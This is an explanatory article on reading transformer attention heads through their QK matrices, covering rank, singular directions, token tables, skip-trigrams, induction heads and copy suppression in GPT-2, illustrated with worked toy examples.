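# Interpreting QK circuits in transformer attention: how W_Q^T W_K sets attention patterns, and what low rank has to do with legibility

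## How an attention head decides where to look

A transformer is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current language models are transformers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation. It dropped the recurrent networks that most translation systems then used, leaving attention as the only operation that moves information between positions in the text. Each attention layer is made up of units called heads, eight in the original model. At every position, a head assigns a weight to each token it can draw on, then mixes information from those tokens in proportion to the weights.

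The attention weights depend on two learned matrices, W_Q and W_K, only through their product, W_Q^T W_K, which is called the head's QK matrix. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out the detailed computations inside trained networks, care about this matrix because a person who could read it would know a good deal about which tokens the head picks out before running the model on any text. Some heads seem as if they can be read this way. For example, a head that almost always attends to the previous token is legible, meaning that a short rule describes its behaviour and also predicts it on new text. The QK matrix also has low rank, which means that it uses few independent directions for its size. Low rank may partly explain why heads are legible, but researchers disagree about how much.

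### From vectors to weights

Every position i in the text has a vector x_i. It starts as the token's embedding, a learned list of numbers that represents the token, and each layer adds its output to this vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. They treat it as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own and every layer reads from it and writes to it. The number of entries in the vector, usually written d_model, is in the hundreds for a small model and can reach tens of thousands for a large one.

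A head works with much shorter vectors, of length d_head. The matrix W_Q turns the residual vector at position i into a query, q_i = W_Q x_i, and W_K turns the vector at position j into a key, k_j = W_K x_j. (The head really works from a normalized copy of x, a complication that can wait.) Position i is the query position, whose vector the head is about to update. Position j is a key position, a candidate to draw on. The attention score for the pair is the dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of d_head:

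score(i,j) = q_i · k_j / √d_head = x_i^T W_Q^T W_K x_j / √d_head

The second form only substitutes the definitions of q_i and k_j, leaving two residual vectors with one matrix between them.

Dividing by √d_head keeps the scores from growing too large. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d_head. For a head with 64 dimensions, the standard deviation is 8, and a gap of 8 between two scores makes one attention weight about 3,000 times the other. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that such large values push the next step, the softmax, into a region where gradients almost vanish and training stalls. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook account of deep learning theory, gives much the same reason: without the division, a head may put nearly all its weight on one token early in training, before it has learned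 which tokens are useful. The factor doesn't complicate interpretation because it is the same for every pair of tokens, and Elhage and colleagues leave it out of their formula.

Before the scores become weights, the model applies a causal mask. A language model has to predict the next token from the tokens so far, so a position must not draw on later ones. The mask sets every score with j > i to minus infinity. The softmax then turns each row of scores into positive numbers that sum to one:

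A(i,j) = exp(score(i,j)) / Σ_m exp(score(i,m)), with m running over the positions up to and including i

These weights are the attention pattern. A masked score contributes exp(−∞) = 0, so the pattern is a lower-triangular matrix with one row for each query position. The ratio of two weights in the same row is the exponential of the difference between their scores, because the softmax denominator cancels. A key whose score is higher by 1 gets about 2.7 times the weight, and one whose score is higher by 6 gets about 400 times the weight.

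A second product, W_O W_V, called the OV circuit, determines what the head copies from an attended token and in which direction of the residual stream the head writes it.

The term "QK circuit" refers to the whole path that produces a head's attention scores, from the tokens or earlier layers through the QK matrix. In the first layer this path is short, because the residual stream holds little besides token embeddings. In later layers, x_i and x_j also contain what earlier layers wrote to the residual stream.

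### The dogs bark

Take the text "the dogs bark" and a toy residual stream with three entries, which stand for "determiner", "noun" and "verb". The vector for "the" is (1, 0, 0), the vector for "dogs" is (0, 1, 0) and the vector for "bark" is (0, 0, 1). The head has d_head = 1, so each query and each key is a single number, and the division by √d_head changes nothing. Let the query read "verb" with weight 2 and the key read "noun" with weight 3:

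W_Q = (0, 0, 2) and W_K = (0, 3, 0)

The query at "bark" is 2, and the keys at "the", "dogs" and "bark" are 0, 3 and 0, so the scores from "bark" are 0, 6 and 0. Their exponentials are 1, about 403.4, and 1, which add up to about 405.4. "Dogs" therefore gets 403.4 / 405.4, or about 0.995 of the attention, and each of the other two words gets about 0.0025. A person would correctly describe this head with the rule "verbs attend to earlier nouns".

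The QK matrix here is a 3 × 3 table with a 6 in the row for "verb" and the column for "noun", and zeros everywhere else. The matrix isn't symmetric, so a verb at the query position raises the score of a noun at the key position, but a noun query doesn't raise the score of a verb key. Textbooks, including *From Approximation to Emergence*, often describe attention scores as similarities. That is a fair description of q_i and k_j, which are in the same small space, but it is misleading when applied to the tokens, because "bark" and "dogs" have no entry in common and still produce the highest score in the table.

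In the row for "dogs", the query is 0, so both available scores are 0 and the head splits its attention evenly between "the" and "dogs". In the row for "the", there is only one token to attend to, so it gets a weight of 1. The weights in each row must sum to one even when nothing matches. Elhage and colleagues observe that heads sometimes handle this by attending to certain tokens with small value vectors, so that little gets copied. You can infer almost nothing about the text from high attention on such a token.

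The attention weight also depends on the length of the text. Suppose "dogs" still scores 6 from "bark", but a thousand other tokens each score 0. The weight on "dogs" falls to 403.4 / 1,403.4, or about 0.29, even though its score and the QK matrix haven't changed.

### Why the product is the thing to study

In the toy head, changing the query weight on "verb" from 2 to 20 and the key weight on "noun" from 3 to 0.3 leaves the score at 6. Flipping the signs of the original weights, to −2 and −3, also leaves it at 6. Someone who looked only at the query would conclude that the head responds strongly to verbs in the first version and negatively in the second, although the head does the same thing in both.

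The general case works in the same way. Take any invertible matrix M with d_head rows and columns, replace W_Q by M W_Q, and replace W_K by M^-T W_K, where M^-T is the inverse of the transpose of M. Then

(M W_Q)^T (M^-T W_K) = W_Q^T M^T M^-T W_K = W_Q^T W_K

and every score stays the same, for every text. M can be a rotation that mixes all 64 or 128 coordinates of the queries and keys, or it can stretch some coordinates and shrink others. If a researcher finds that the seventeenth coordinate of a query is large on verbs, this may be true of the weights as training left them, but an equivalent model exists in which some other mixture of coordinates has that property. Single query and key coordinates mean nothing by themselves. Biases, the constants that some models add to queries and keys, do not spoil the argument: *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) writes out the same transformation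 with the biases included, and each bias simply takes the same factor as its matrix.

The converse also holds. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) proves that if two settings of an attention layer's weights compute the same function, their QK products must match, and so must their OV products. The proof assumes that the matrices have full rank and that no two heads have the same QK product. Under those assumptions, M and a similar matrix on the OV side are the only freedom within a head, so the QK product keeps everything about W_Q and W_K that affects the output. The theorem also covers grouped-query attention, common in recent models, in which several query heads share one key matrix to save memory and must therefore share M. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026), which studies how far gradients can be trusted when a network's weights are rewritten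 without changing its function, also treats the two products as a head's invariants. It adds that rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys according to their position in the text, generally restrict the choice of M.

This point is also useful outside interpretability. In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) average the weights of independently trained models. Naive averaging fails badly because two models can do similar things with weights that look unrelated. Li and Shen therefore match heads between models by comparing their QK and OV products rather than the raw matrices, then undo the remaining freedoms, including the choice of M. Language models of 160 million parameters could then be averaged with almost no loss in performance on WikiText, a standard collection of Wikipedia text, while models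 with billions of parameters still lost a little. The result depends on several symmetries at once, so it doesn't test M alone, but it is consistent with the claim that raw query and key weights are a poor guide to what a head does.

The QK matrix W = W_Q^T W_K still depends on an arbitrary choice of axes. Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream has no preferred axes, so rotating it, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, leaves the model's behavior unchanged. Under a rotation G, W becomes G W G^T, and nearly every entry changes. The toy example hid this problem by naming the axes. In a trained model the axes have no labels, and the entry in row 212 and column 1,040 of a QK matrix is as meaningless as the seventeenth coordinate of a query. The matrix acts on directions in the residual stream, so a reader has to find meaningful directions before interpreting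 the numbers.

### What the softmax throws away

The attention pattern depends only on the differences between scores in a row. Adding the same number c to every score in a row multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of the softmax by exp(c), which cancels. If the scores from "bark" were 100, 106 and 100, "dogs" would still get 0.995. Any term that depends only on the query position therefore leaves the pattern unchanged.

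Biases show what this means in practice. With a query bias b_Q and a key bias b_K, the dot product of query and key has four parts:

x_i^T W_Q^T W_K x_j + b_Q^T W_K x_j + x_i^T W_Q^T b_K + b_Q^T b_K

The last two terms don't involve j, so they add the same amount to every score in the row and cancel in the softmax. In a model without rotary embeddings, the key bias therefore has no effect on attention. The second term depends only on the key position, so it makes some tokens attract attention whatever the query. Elhage and colleagues avoid writing these terms separately by adding an entry to the residual stream that always equals 1, which makes the biases ordinary columns of W_Q and W_K.

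Anything all the key positions have in common, such as a constant vector in the residual stream at every token, also cancels, because it adds the same amount to every score in a row. A head can therefore choose between tokens only by how they differ. The same cancellation makes scores hard to compare across rows. A score of 6 from "bark" and a score of 6 from another word can produce quite different weights, depending on the other scores in each row, and Elhage and colleagues concede that there is no obviously right way to put different queries on a common scale.

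### Rank and singular directions

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it uses. The QK matrix is d_model by d_model, but the score it produces depends only on the d_head numbers in q_i and the d_head numbers in k_j, so its rank can't exceed d_head. In the model of Vaswani and colleagues, d_head was 64 and d_model was 512. Elhage and colleagues give 64 or 128 as common values for d_head, and say it is typically between a tenth and a hundredth of d_model.

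For a head with d_head = 128 in a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, the QK matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while W_Q and W_K together have about 1 million. Models compute separate queries and keys to reduce the computation, and no one runs a model with the merged matrix, which Elhage and colleagues call "horribly inefficient". The head's low rank also means that on the key side there are at least 3,968 independent directions that can be added to x_j in any amount without changing a score. The same holds on the query side. McCormick's *Patterns and Messages*, a tutorial built around the merged matrices, similarly argues for separating efficiency from explanation. It describes the QK matrix as turning the vector of each token that may be attended to into a "pattern", a vector as long as the residual stream. The score measures how well the query token's vector lines up with that pattern.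 For "dogs", the pattern is (0, 0, 6), or six times the "verb" direction.

A rank of 128 still leaves a lot to read. The standard way to put the contents of such a matrix in order is the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces. Applied to the QK matrix, with the factor 1/√d_head included, it gives

score(i,j) = Σ_k σ_k (u_k · x_i)(v_k · x_j)

Each u_k is a unit vector on the query side, paired with a unit vector v_k on the key side. The u_k are orthogonal to one another, and so are the v_k. The singular values σ_k are nonnegative and in descending order, and at most d_head of them are nonzero. For each k, the head projects the query token onto u_k and the key token onto v_k, multiplies the two results and weights the product by σ_k. It then adds up the weighted products. The toy head has a single term, in which u_1 is "verb", v_1 is "noun" and σ_1 is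 6.

These directions come from the product W_Q^T W_K, so unlike query and key coordinates, they don't depend on M. If the singular values all differ, the product determines each pair up to flipping the signs of u_k and v_k together. *SVD-Attention* (2026), which uses the decomposition to look for parts of a head that are never used on real text, notes that the query and key directions generally differ, as they do for verbs and nouns. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) compares each pair to a key and a lock, because a term contributes to the score only when the query token has some of u_k and the key token has some of v_k. Unlike a lock, which is either open or shut, a term varies in degree, and it lowers the score when one reading is positive and the other is negative.

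The singular values also give the matrix an effective rank, the number of directions that carry most of its weight. A head's matrix may have rank 128 but only five large singular values. Keeping the first few terms of the sum gives the best approximation to the matrix possible with that many terms, if errors in all entries count equally. However, real residual vectors do not point in all directions equally often. A direction with a modest σ_k can matter a great deal if the text often produces vectors with large components along it, and one with a large σ_k contributes little if those components are always small.

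### Features, and four ways to read the matrix

"Noun" and "verb" in the toy example are features. A feature is a direction in the residual stream that represents some property of the text, such as "first name" or "inside a quotation". Trained models seem to need more features than their residual streams have dimensions. Elhage and colleagues give the example of a 50-layer model, where by layer 25 the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by about a hundred to one. A model can store more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not at right angles, which is called superposition.

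Superposition causes interference. Suppose that "the" in the toy text has 0.1 of "noun" in its vector. Its score from "bark" then rises from 0 to 0.6, and the share of attention on "dogs" falls from 0.995 to 0.993. This hardly matters in a three-word text, but such small effects can add up over thousands of tokens and features.

Researchers train sparse autoencoders to recover features from superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large learned set.

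The score is linear in x_i and in x_j, so splitting these vectors into sums splits the score too. If each vector is a sum of 50 pieces, the score is exactly the sum of 2,500 terms, one for each pair of pieces. The pieces can be features or the outputs of earlier layers and heads. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) splits the residual stream into these earlier outputs to trace a score back to its causes. In K-composition, a term from Elhage and colleagues, an earlier head writes something at a position and a later head uses it as part of the key there. Induction heads, which continue a passage that has occurred before, depend on K-composition.

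The same attention score can be split exactly in many ways, and the algebra doesn't determine which one to use. Researchers have proposed four ways to choose. Elhage and colleagues start from tokens, because only the token axes come with labels. They multiply the QK matrix by the embeddings on both sides to get a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, and they read its large entries as rules about which token attends to which.

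Other researchers start from the low rank. They consider a head legible because it has only a few strong pairs of singular directions, and one can try to interpret each pair. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) surveys work that interprets transformer weights this way, including research on whether the singular directions of QK matrices match features. Features in superposition are not orthogonal, so singular directions, which are orthogonal by construction, need not match them.

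That mismatch is one reason for a third approach, which explains attention by pairs of learned features, one on the query side and one on the key side. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) argues that a dot product gives only one number and hides how the two tokens interact. The paper still looks for low-rank structure, in the form of small subspaces of the queries and keys that each correspond to one feature, but it doesn't rely on the singular directions of the weights alone to find them.

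The last position, which critics have argued since 2019, is that attention patterns are a poor guide to which tokens the output depends on. On this view, one can fully explain why "bark" attends to "dogs" and still not know whether the model's next word depends on "dogs". Vaswani and colleagues had suggested in 2017 that attention might make models easier to interpret, and they printed patterns that seemed to follow the grammar of the sentence.

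Researchers therefore disagree about which directions to write the residual vectors in, whether a few terms are enough to explain a score, and whether explaining a score lets anyone predict what the model will do. They also disagree about whether a single head is the right unit to study. The toy head did one job without other heads, but it is far from clear that heads in large models have only one job or work alone.

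## First view: the weights can be read as rules about tokens

Reading a QK matrix through tokens works best in a transformer that has one attention layer and no MLP layers. MLP layers are the blocks of neurons that alternate with attention in an ordinary transformer and hold about two thirds of its parameters. Without them, and leaving position aside, every vector that a head reads in a one-layer model is the embedding of a single token, so its direction can be labeled with that token. In 2021 Elhage and colleagues studied models of this kind, typically with 12 heads of 64 dimensions each, and tried to recover from the weights alone which token attends to which.

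### The table of tokens

Write W_E for the embedding matrix, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying it onto both sides of the QK matrix gives

W_E^T W_Q^T W_K W_E

The entry in row a and column b is the score, up to the factor 1/√d_head, that the head gives when token a is at the query position and token b is at a key position. Unlike the QK matrix, this table doesn't depend on the arbitrary axes of the residual stream, because rotating the stream changes both W_E and the QK matrix, and the changes cancel. In the first layer of these models, the normalized copy of x depends only on the token, so we can account for normalization by normalizing each column of W_E beforehand.

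The OV circuit gives a second table of the same size, W_U W_O W_V W_E. The unembedding matrix W_U turns a residual vector into logits, one number for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Column b of this table therefore lists how much the head raises or lowers each possible next token's logit when it attends only to b.

The two tables, one pair per head, account for nearly everything in the model. The logits at position i are

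logits(i) = W_U W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A_h(i,j) · W_U W_O^h W_V^h W_E t_j

where h runs over the heads and t_j is a vector with a 1 in the place of the token at position j and zeros elsewhere. The first term involves only the current token, so all it can learn is which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". The rest goes through the heads. If you hold the attention patterns fixed, the logits are a linear function of the tokens, which is the reason Elhage and colleagues give for studying the two tables separately.

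### Skip-trigrams and their bugs

A large entry in the QK table combines with a large entry in the OV table to form a rule about three tokens. Elhage and colleagues call this rule a skip-trigram. It consists of an earlier token, a gap of any length, the current token and the next token. In "keep … in mind", the token "in" attends back to "keep", and this attention raises the logit of "mind".

Some of the rules make sense only with background knowledge. After "Israel", the token "K" makes "nes" more likely, because Israel's parliament is the Knesset. Other rules come from the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. It may treat " Ralph" with a space in front as one token but split "Ralph" at the start of a paragraph into "R" and "alph". Some heads partly specialize in this case, attending from "R" to an earlier " Ralph" and making "alph" more likely. Most heads in these models use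 much of their capacity for some form of copying. Their OV tables make an attended token more likely to come next, and their QK tables limit attention to tokens that could plausibly come next.

The division of labour between the two tables also forces certain mistakes. For an earlier token a, a current token b and a next token c, a single head's effect on the logit has the form

f(a,b,c) = f1(a,b) · f2(a,c)

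where f1 is the attention from b to a, and f2 is the effect of attending to a on the logit of c. Suppose the head should learn both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Let "in" and "at" each give "keep" half of their attention, and let full attention to "keep" raise "mind" and "bay" by 2 each. Then "in mind" and "at bay" each gain 1, as they should. But "in bay" and "at mind" gain 1 as well. Lowering the effect on "bay" to zero would remove "in bay" and take the correct "at bay" with it, and cutting the attention from "at" has the same problem. With one head there is no way out, although a second head could take over one of the phrases, and the direct term could make "bay" less likely after "in" everywhere.

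Elhage and colleagues found many such bugs in the tables and think the model probably gains from the trade overall. The bugs are also the best argument for reading the weights this way, because someone who tested the model from outside would have no particular reason to try "keep … at mind", while someone reading the weights can see it directly. Elhage and colleagues did not measure how much the bugs increase prediction error, or whether larger models still have them.

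### What the table leaves to do

With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries, and every head has two tables. Elhage and colleagues compare understanding a head this way to understanding a giant linear regression or a large database. The algorithm is no longer mysterious, but nobody can hold all of it in mind. The QK table is highly redundant, since its rank can't exceed 64 and the head's W_Q and W_K contain fewer than 100,000 weights between them. Elhage and colleagues expected that some decomposition would summarize it well, but they did not have one they were satisfied with.

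Searching for the largest entries is a reasonable start, but scores for different queries have no common scale. The largest entry in the table may be in a row where every entry is large, in which case it doesn't show where the head attends. A small entry can also mislead, since a head may have no weight on a pair of tokens only because another head already handles that pair.

I think anyone who takes the list of rules literally faces a more serious difficulty than the size of the table.

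Attention to one key reduces attention to the others. Suppose that, with "in" as the query, "keep" scores 6 and a token that occurs only in program code scores 12. If the code token appears earlier in the text, it gets about 400 times as much weight as "keep", so the rule "keep … in mind" has almost no effect. If the head writes nothing when it attends to the code token, no skip-trigram will show this effect. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the attention pattern depends on all the earlier tokens. A one-layer model can therefore compute things that no sum of skip-trigrams can, and a list of skip-trigrams is an approximation whose quality depends on the text.

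*Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) computes the same table for the first layer of an ordinary language model, the small version of GPT-2. This OpenAI model from 2019 has 12 layers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. When the query is "iens", " sap" scores highest of all key tokens in two of the layer's 12 heads, and the two tokens together spell "sapiens". When the query is " Jackson", one head ranks " Peter", " Jesse" and " Michael" highest.

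Kamoda and colleagues tested the rule "attend to the other half of the word" beyond chosen examples. They took each token as the query and measured how well high scores pick out the tokens that often come just before it in web text, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.88 for the best head and 0.29 for the worst, so the rule fits some heads and not others. One head that fits the rule badly gives its highest scores to pairs of identical tokens.

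GPT-2 adds a position vector to each embedding and has biases, so its attention score splits into six terms, and the token table is only one of them. Kamoda and colleagues found that three of the others, which involve position or the key token alone, also affect the attention pattern considerably.

### Induction heads

A second attention layer makes a different kind of rule possible. Suppose the tokenizer splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley", and the text has mentioned the name once and has just reached "D" again. A one-layer model can attend from "D" to "urs" only if its table happens to have a high entry for that pair. An induction head does it for any pair of tokens, in four steps:

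1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from "urs" to the "D" just before it, and writes a transformed copy of "D" into the residual stream at "urs".
2. In the second layer, the induction head computes its key at "urs" from everything in the residual stream there, including that copy of "D". This is K-composition.
3. The query at the second "D" comes from the token "D". The QK matrix gives a high score when the query token matches the token that the previous-token head wrote, so the second "D" attends to "urs".
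4. The OV circuit copies "urs" and raises its logit.

Write P for the OV matrix of the previous-token head, and suppose that this head puts all its attention on the token before. The vector at key position j is then x_j + P x_(j−1), where the x's are token embeddings, and the score from position i, leaving out the scale factor and the query-side additions, is

x_i^T W x_j + x_i^T W P x_(j−1)

The first term is the earlier token table. The second compares the current token with the token before the key position, using its own table, W_E^T W P W_E. In an induction head, this table should have high values on the diagonal, where the two tokens are the same. With 12 heads in the first layer, the vector on each side is a sum of 13 pieces, so the full score has 169 terms, and the explanation covers one of them.

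Elhage and colleagues tested the account on sequences of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary and repeated three times. Knowing which tokens usually follow which doesn't help on such text, but the induction heads still attended to the token that had followed the previous occurrence of the current one. When there is no previous occurrence, these heads attend to a special token at the start of the text and do almost nothing. The sequences look nothing like the training data, so a rule that holds on them is more than a summary of ordinary text. The test doesn't rule out that the same heads do other things on ordinary text.

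Later work on how such heads form also points to a simple structure. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, trained a modified two-layer transformer on a minimal task that requires it to learn associations from its context. They proved that training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the parameters, and found in experiments that only 3 of those dimensions account for the appearance of the induction head. The proof relies on the simplified task and architecture, so the numbers don't carry over directly to a full language model.

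### Eigenvalues and a corrected diagram

Running the heads on random tokens tests what they do. To check the mechanism in the weights, Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues to measure whether a table matches tokens to themselves. An eigenvector v of a matrix M satisfies M v = λ v, where λ is its eigenvalue. Here v is a weighted mixture of tokens, and if λ is real and positive, the mixture gets a positive score when it appears on both the query side and the key side. A matching table should therefore have mostly positive eigenvalues, whereas a random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many complex ones.

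Computing the eigenvalues takes little computation despite the size of the table. The products AB and BA have the same nonzero eigenvalues, so one can reorder the factors and work with a 64 × 64 matrix instead of one with 50,000 rows. Elhage and colleagues plotted each head by how positive its eigenvalues were in the matching table and the OV table. All the induction heads were in the extreme corner where both are strongly positive.

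They also considered whether the test was circular, since they had first noticed these heads for their strong K-composition. It isn't, because the strength of composition doesn't determine the signs of the eigenvalues. Reversing the sign of every entry in the QK matrix would make every positive eigenvalue negative without changing the strength of composition.

Positive eigenvalues don't prove that every token matches itself. For example, a two-token table with rows (5, −4) and (2, −1) has eigenvalues 3 and 1, but the second token, as a query, gives the first token a score of 2 and itself a score of −1, so it attends more to the first token. This can happen because the eigenvectors need not be at right angles. Positive eigenvalues do show that tokens match themselves on average, because the eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal. Elhage and colleagues treat the statistic as strong evidence,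 consistent with what they saw when they inspected the tables, but say it isn't a perfect definition.

The evidence on composition in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* needed a correction. K-composition was meant to be measured by multiplying the later head's QK matrix by the earlier head's OV matrix and taking the Frobenius norm of the product (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), relative to the norms of the two matrices. The original diagram showed composition with only one first-layer head, the previous-token head. But the software had reordered the factors to save time, which is valid for eigenvalues but not for this norm. It therefore accidentally measured how much an induction head's query draws on the subspace into which the previous-token head moves information. That quantity is high for exactly the mechanism the paper proposed and filters out other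 kinds of composition.

In the corrected diagram, the previous-token head is as important as before, but two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The basic mechanism is unchanged, though the model's induction heads may match more than one earlier token.

### Copy suppression in GPT-2

Multiplying matrices along a path works as long as everything on the path is linear once the attention patterns are fixed. MLP layers are not linear, so in an ordinary model a head above one has no exact token table. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports that this made weight and eigenvalue analysis much more complicated in larger models. The paper instead defines an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens, where the head attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence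 and raises that token's logit. Many of these heads also seem to complete patterns whose tokens are similar rather than identical.

A token table can still serve as a test on idealized inputs. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) uses one to explain a head in the eleventh of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love". The head attends from "and" back to "love" and lowers the logit of "love", which raises the probability of "war". McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression.

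For this to work, the query has to depend on the token the model is about to predict, while the current token is only "and". Each row of W_U is the direction that raises one token's logit, so predictions have token labels too. McDougall and colleagues therefore put W_U on the query side of the table. On the key side they put the output of the first MLP layer for each token, which in GPT-2 represents the token better than the embedding does. When they subtracted the embedding from the residual stream just after that layer, the model's average prediction error fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044.

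If the head suppresses copies, each predicted token should score highest with its own earlier occurrence. In 95.72% of the rows, the diagonal entry was the largest of about 50,000. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so the head could simply be matching similar vectors. But when McDougall and colleagues used the first MLP layer's output on both sides, the diagonal stood out much less, which counts against that explanation. In the OV circuit, attending to a token put that token among the ten whose logits fell most for 84.70% of tokens.

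They then ran the QK test on every head of GPT-2 Medium, a larger version of the model. The two heads that stood out most were among the three that pushed hardest against the right answer in a separate task about names. This supports the token view, since the weights picked out heads that behaved as predicted. Finding heads this way is unusual. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024), which proposes such projections onto the vocabulary as a primary tool, notes that earlier researchers had mostly used them to confirm what other methods had already found.

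McDougall and colleagues estimate that copy suppression explains 76.9% of the head's behaviour on real text. They deleted everything the head writes directly to the output except what copy suppression predicts, then measured how much of the head's effect on the model's predictions remained. However, they kept the head's real attention weights on the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, so the experiment did not test whether the QK table could produce those weights.

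McDougall and colleagues also ran a stricter version of the test. They recomputed the score for each earlier token using only that token's unembedding direction in the query vector, and 25% of the effect remained. This rose to 61% when they added the directions of related words, such as plurals and capitalized forms, and fitted a scale and an offset for every token in the vocabulary. There was a similar gap on the key side, where reducing the key vectors to the direction that represents the token lowered attention by a median of 0.09, on tokens where attention averaged 0.21.

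By the eleventh layer, the vector at each position is the sum of an embedding, a position vector and the outputs of 120 heads and ten MLP layers. The table covers the part of this vector that lies along token directions, where the rule holds almost perfectly. Another part of the query, perpendicular to the predicted token's direction, also affects where this head attends. In the task about names, much of this part comes from the same earlier heads that write the prediction, but McDougall and colleagues do not know what it represents.

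## Second view: low rank is what makes a head legible

On the second view, the low rank that makes a head's token table so redundant is also why people can describe heads at all. A head that compares tokens along only a few directions can produce only a limited range of attention patterns, and someone who knows the directions can describe those patterns briefly. The argument is clearest at rank one.

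### One direction gives stripes

When a QK matrix has only one nonzero singular value, the sum over singular directions has a single term:

score(i,j) = σ (u · x_i)(v · x_j) = a_i b_j

Here a_i = σ (u · x_i) depends only on the query token, and b_j = v · x_j depends only on the key token. The head ranks the available tokens by b_j, from highest to lowest if a_i is positive and from lowest to highest if a_i is negative, and no query can produce any other order. The size of a_i affects only how strongly the softmax favors the top-ranked tokens, and when a_i is 0 every token gets the same weight.

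For example, suppose five tokens have b = 0, 3, 1, −1 and 0, and the fifth is the query. With a = 2, the query gives 0.98 of its attention to the second token. With a = 1, the second token still gets the most attention, but its share is 0.80. With a = −2, the fourth token gets the most, with 0.78.

If you draw the pattern as a grid, with a row for each query and a column for each key, a token with a high b_j shows up as a bright vertical stripe. The stripe starts at the token's own position and runs down until a token with a higher b_j appears. In rows with a negative a_i, the stripe breaks and a different column is bright. A person looking at the grid might say "this head attends to the last proper name" and be mostly right.

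However, rank one guarantees only the form of that rule. The attention pattern would still have stripes if the numbers b_j were arbitrary. The rule is short only if the tokens with high b_j share a property that a person can name.

### More directions, more patterns

At rank r, each key is a point in r-dimensional space, with coordinates v_k · x_j. Each query defines a direction in that space, with coordinates σ_k (u_k · x_i), and the key farthest along this direction gets the most attention. So a key surrounded by other keys can never get the most attention, whatever the query. At rank one, the keys lie on a line, so only those at the two ends can get the most attention.

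The number of possible orders grows quickly with the rank. Ten keys can appear in 2 orders at rank one and in at most 90 at rank two. At rank nine, all 3,628,800 orders are possible if the keys are suitably placed.

The head from "the dogs bark" needs a second direction as soon as the text contains two nouns. In "the dogs near the cat bark", the old rule gives "dogs" and "cat" a score of 6 each, and each gets just under half of the attention from "bark". Now add a fourth entry to the residual stream for grammatical number, equal to 1 for plural words, −1 for singular words and 0 for words without number. ("Near" has zeros everywhere.) With a second term that matches number, the score becomes

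score(i,j) = 6 · verb_i · noun_j + 2 · number_i · number_j

The plural verb "bark" now gives "dogs" a score of 8 and "cat" a score of 4. The verb gives itself 2, because it matches its own number, and the remaining words get 0. "Dogs" therefore receives 0.98 of the attention and "cat" 0.02. If you replace "bark" with "barks", the two nouns swap scores and attention weights.

No rank-one head could do this. For both verbs, either noun scores higher than "near", so a_i would need the same sign for both verbs, and the two nouns would then have to rank in the same order for each.

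The description of the head has also grown to "verbs attend to earlier nouns, preferably ones that agree in number". This is still incomplete, because the two terms add independently and the second applies to every word that has number, including nouns. Before the second term was added, the query "dogs" split its attention evenly between "the" and itself, but now it gives itself 0.88. To limit agreement to verbs, the model would need a direction in the residual stream that represents "plural verb". Each further term adds a clause to the description, and often an exception.

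### What a few directions cannot do

Induction heads and heads that look for repeated words have to match every token with itself. This is hard in very few dimensions because there isn't enough room to keep the tokens apart. The figures that follow are calculated, not measured from a model.

In the rank-two case, suppose 1,000 tokens are spaced evenly around a circle and each token has the same direction as a query and as a key. If s is the scale of the scores, a token scores s with itself and s · cos(0.36°) with its nearest neighbor, a difference of about 0.00002 s. To get about 150 times the neighbor's attention weight, the matching token needs a score lead of 5, so s has to be about 250,000. Even then, an error of 0.18 degrees in the query's direction is enough for the neighbor to tie.

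Adding a third dimension lowers the required scale to about 700 if the tokens are spread as evenly as possible over a sphere. In 64 dimensions, a scale of about 8 gives a lead of 5 even with random directions, because a typical token has a cosine of only about 0.39 with the closest of the other 999. But the other tokens can together take up much of the attention. If all 1,000 tokens are in the text, the matching token gets only about 0.65 of the attention at a scale of 8, and about 0.98 at a scale of 12.

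A head that matches tokens therefore needs many directions, while a head that picks out names or punctuation can work with one or two. If low rank explains legibility, it should do so best for the second type of head.

### Weight decay and effective rank

The architecture limits the rank to d_head, but the effective rank depends on training. One cause of low effective rank is weight decay, a routine part of training. The optimizer shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, which has roughly the same effect as penalizing the squares of the weights.

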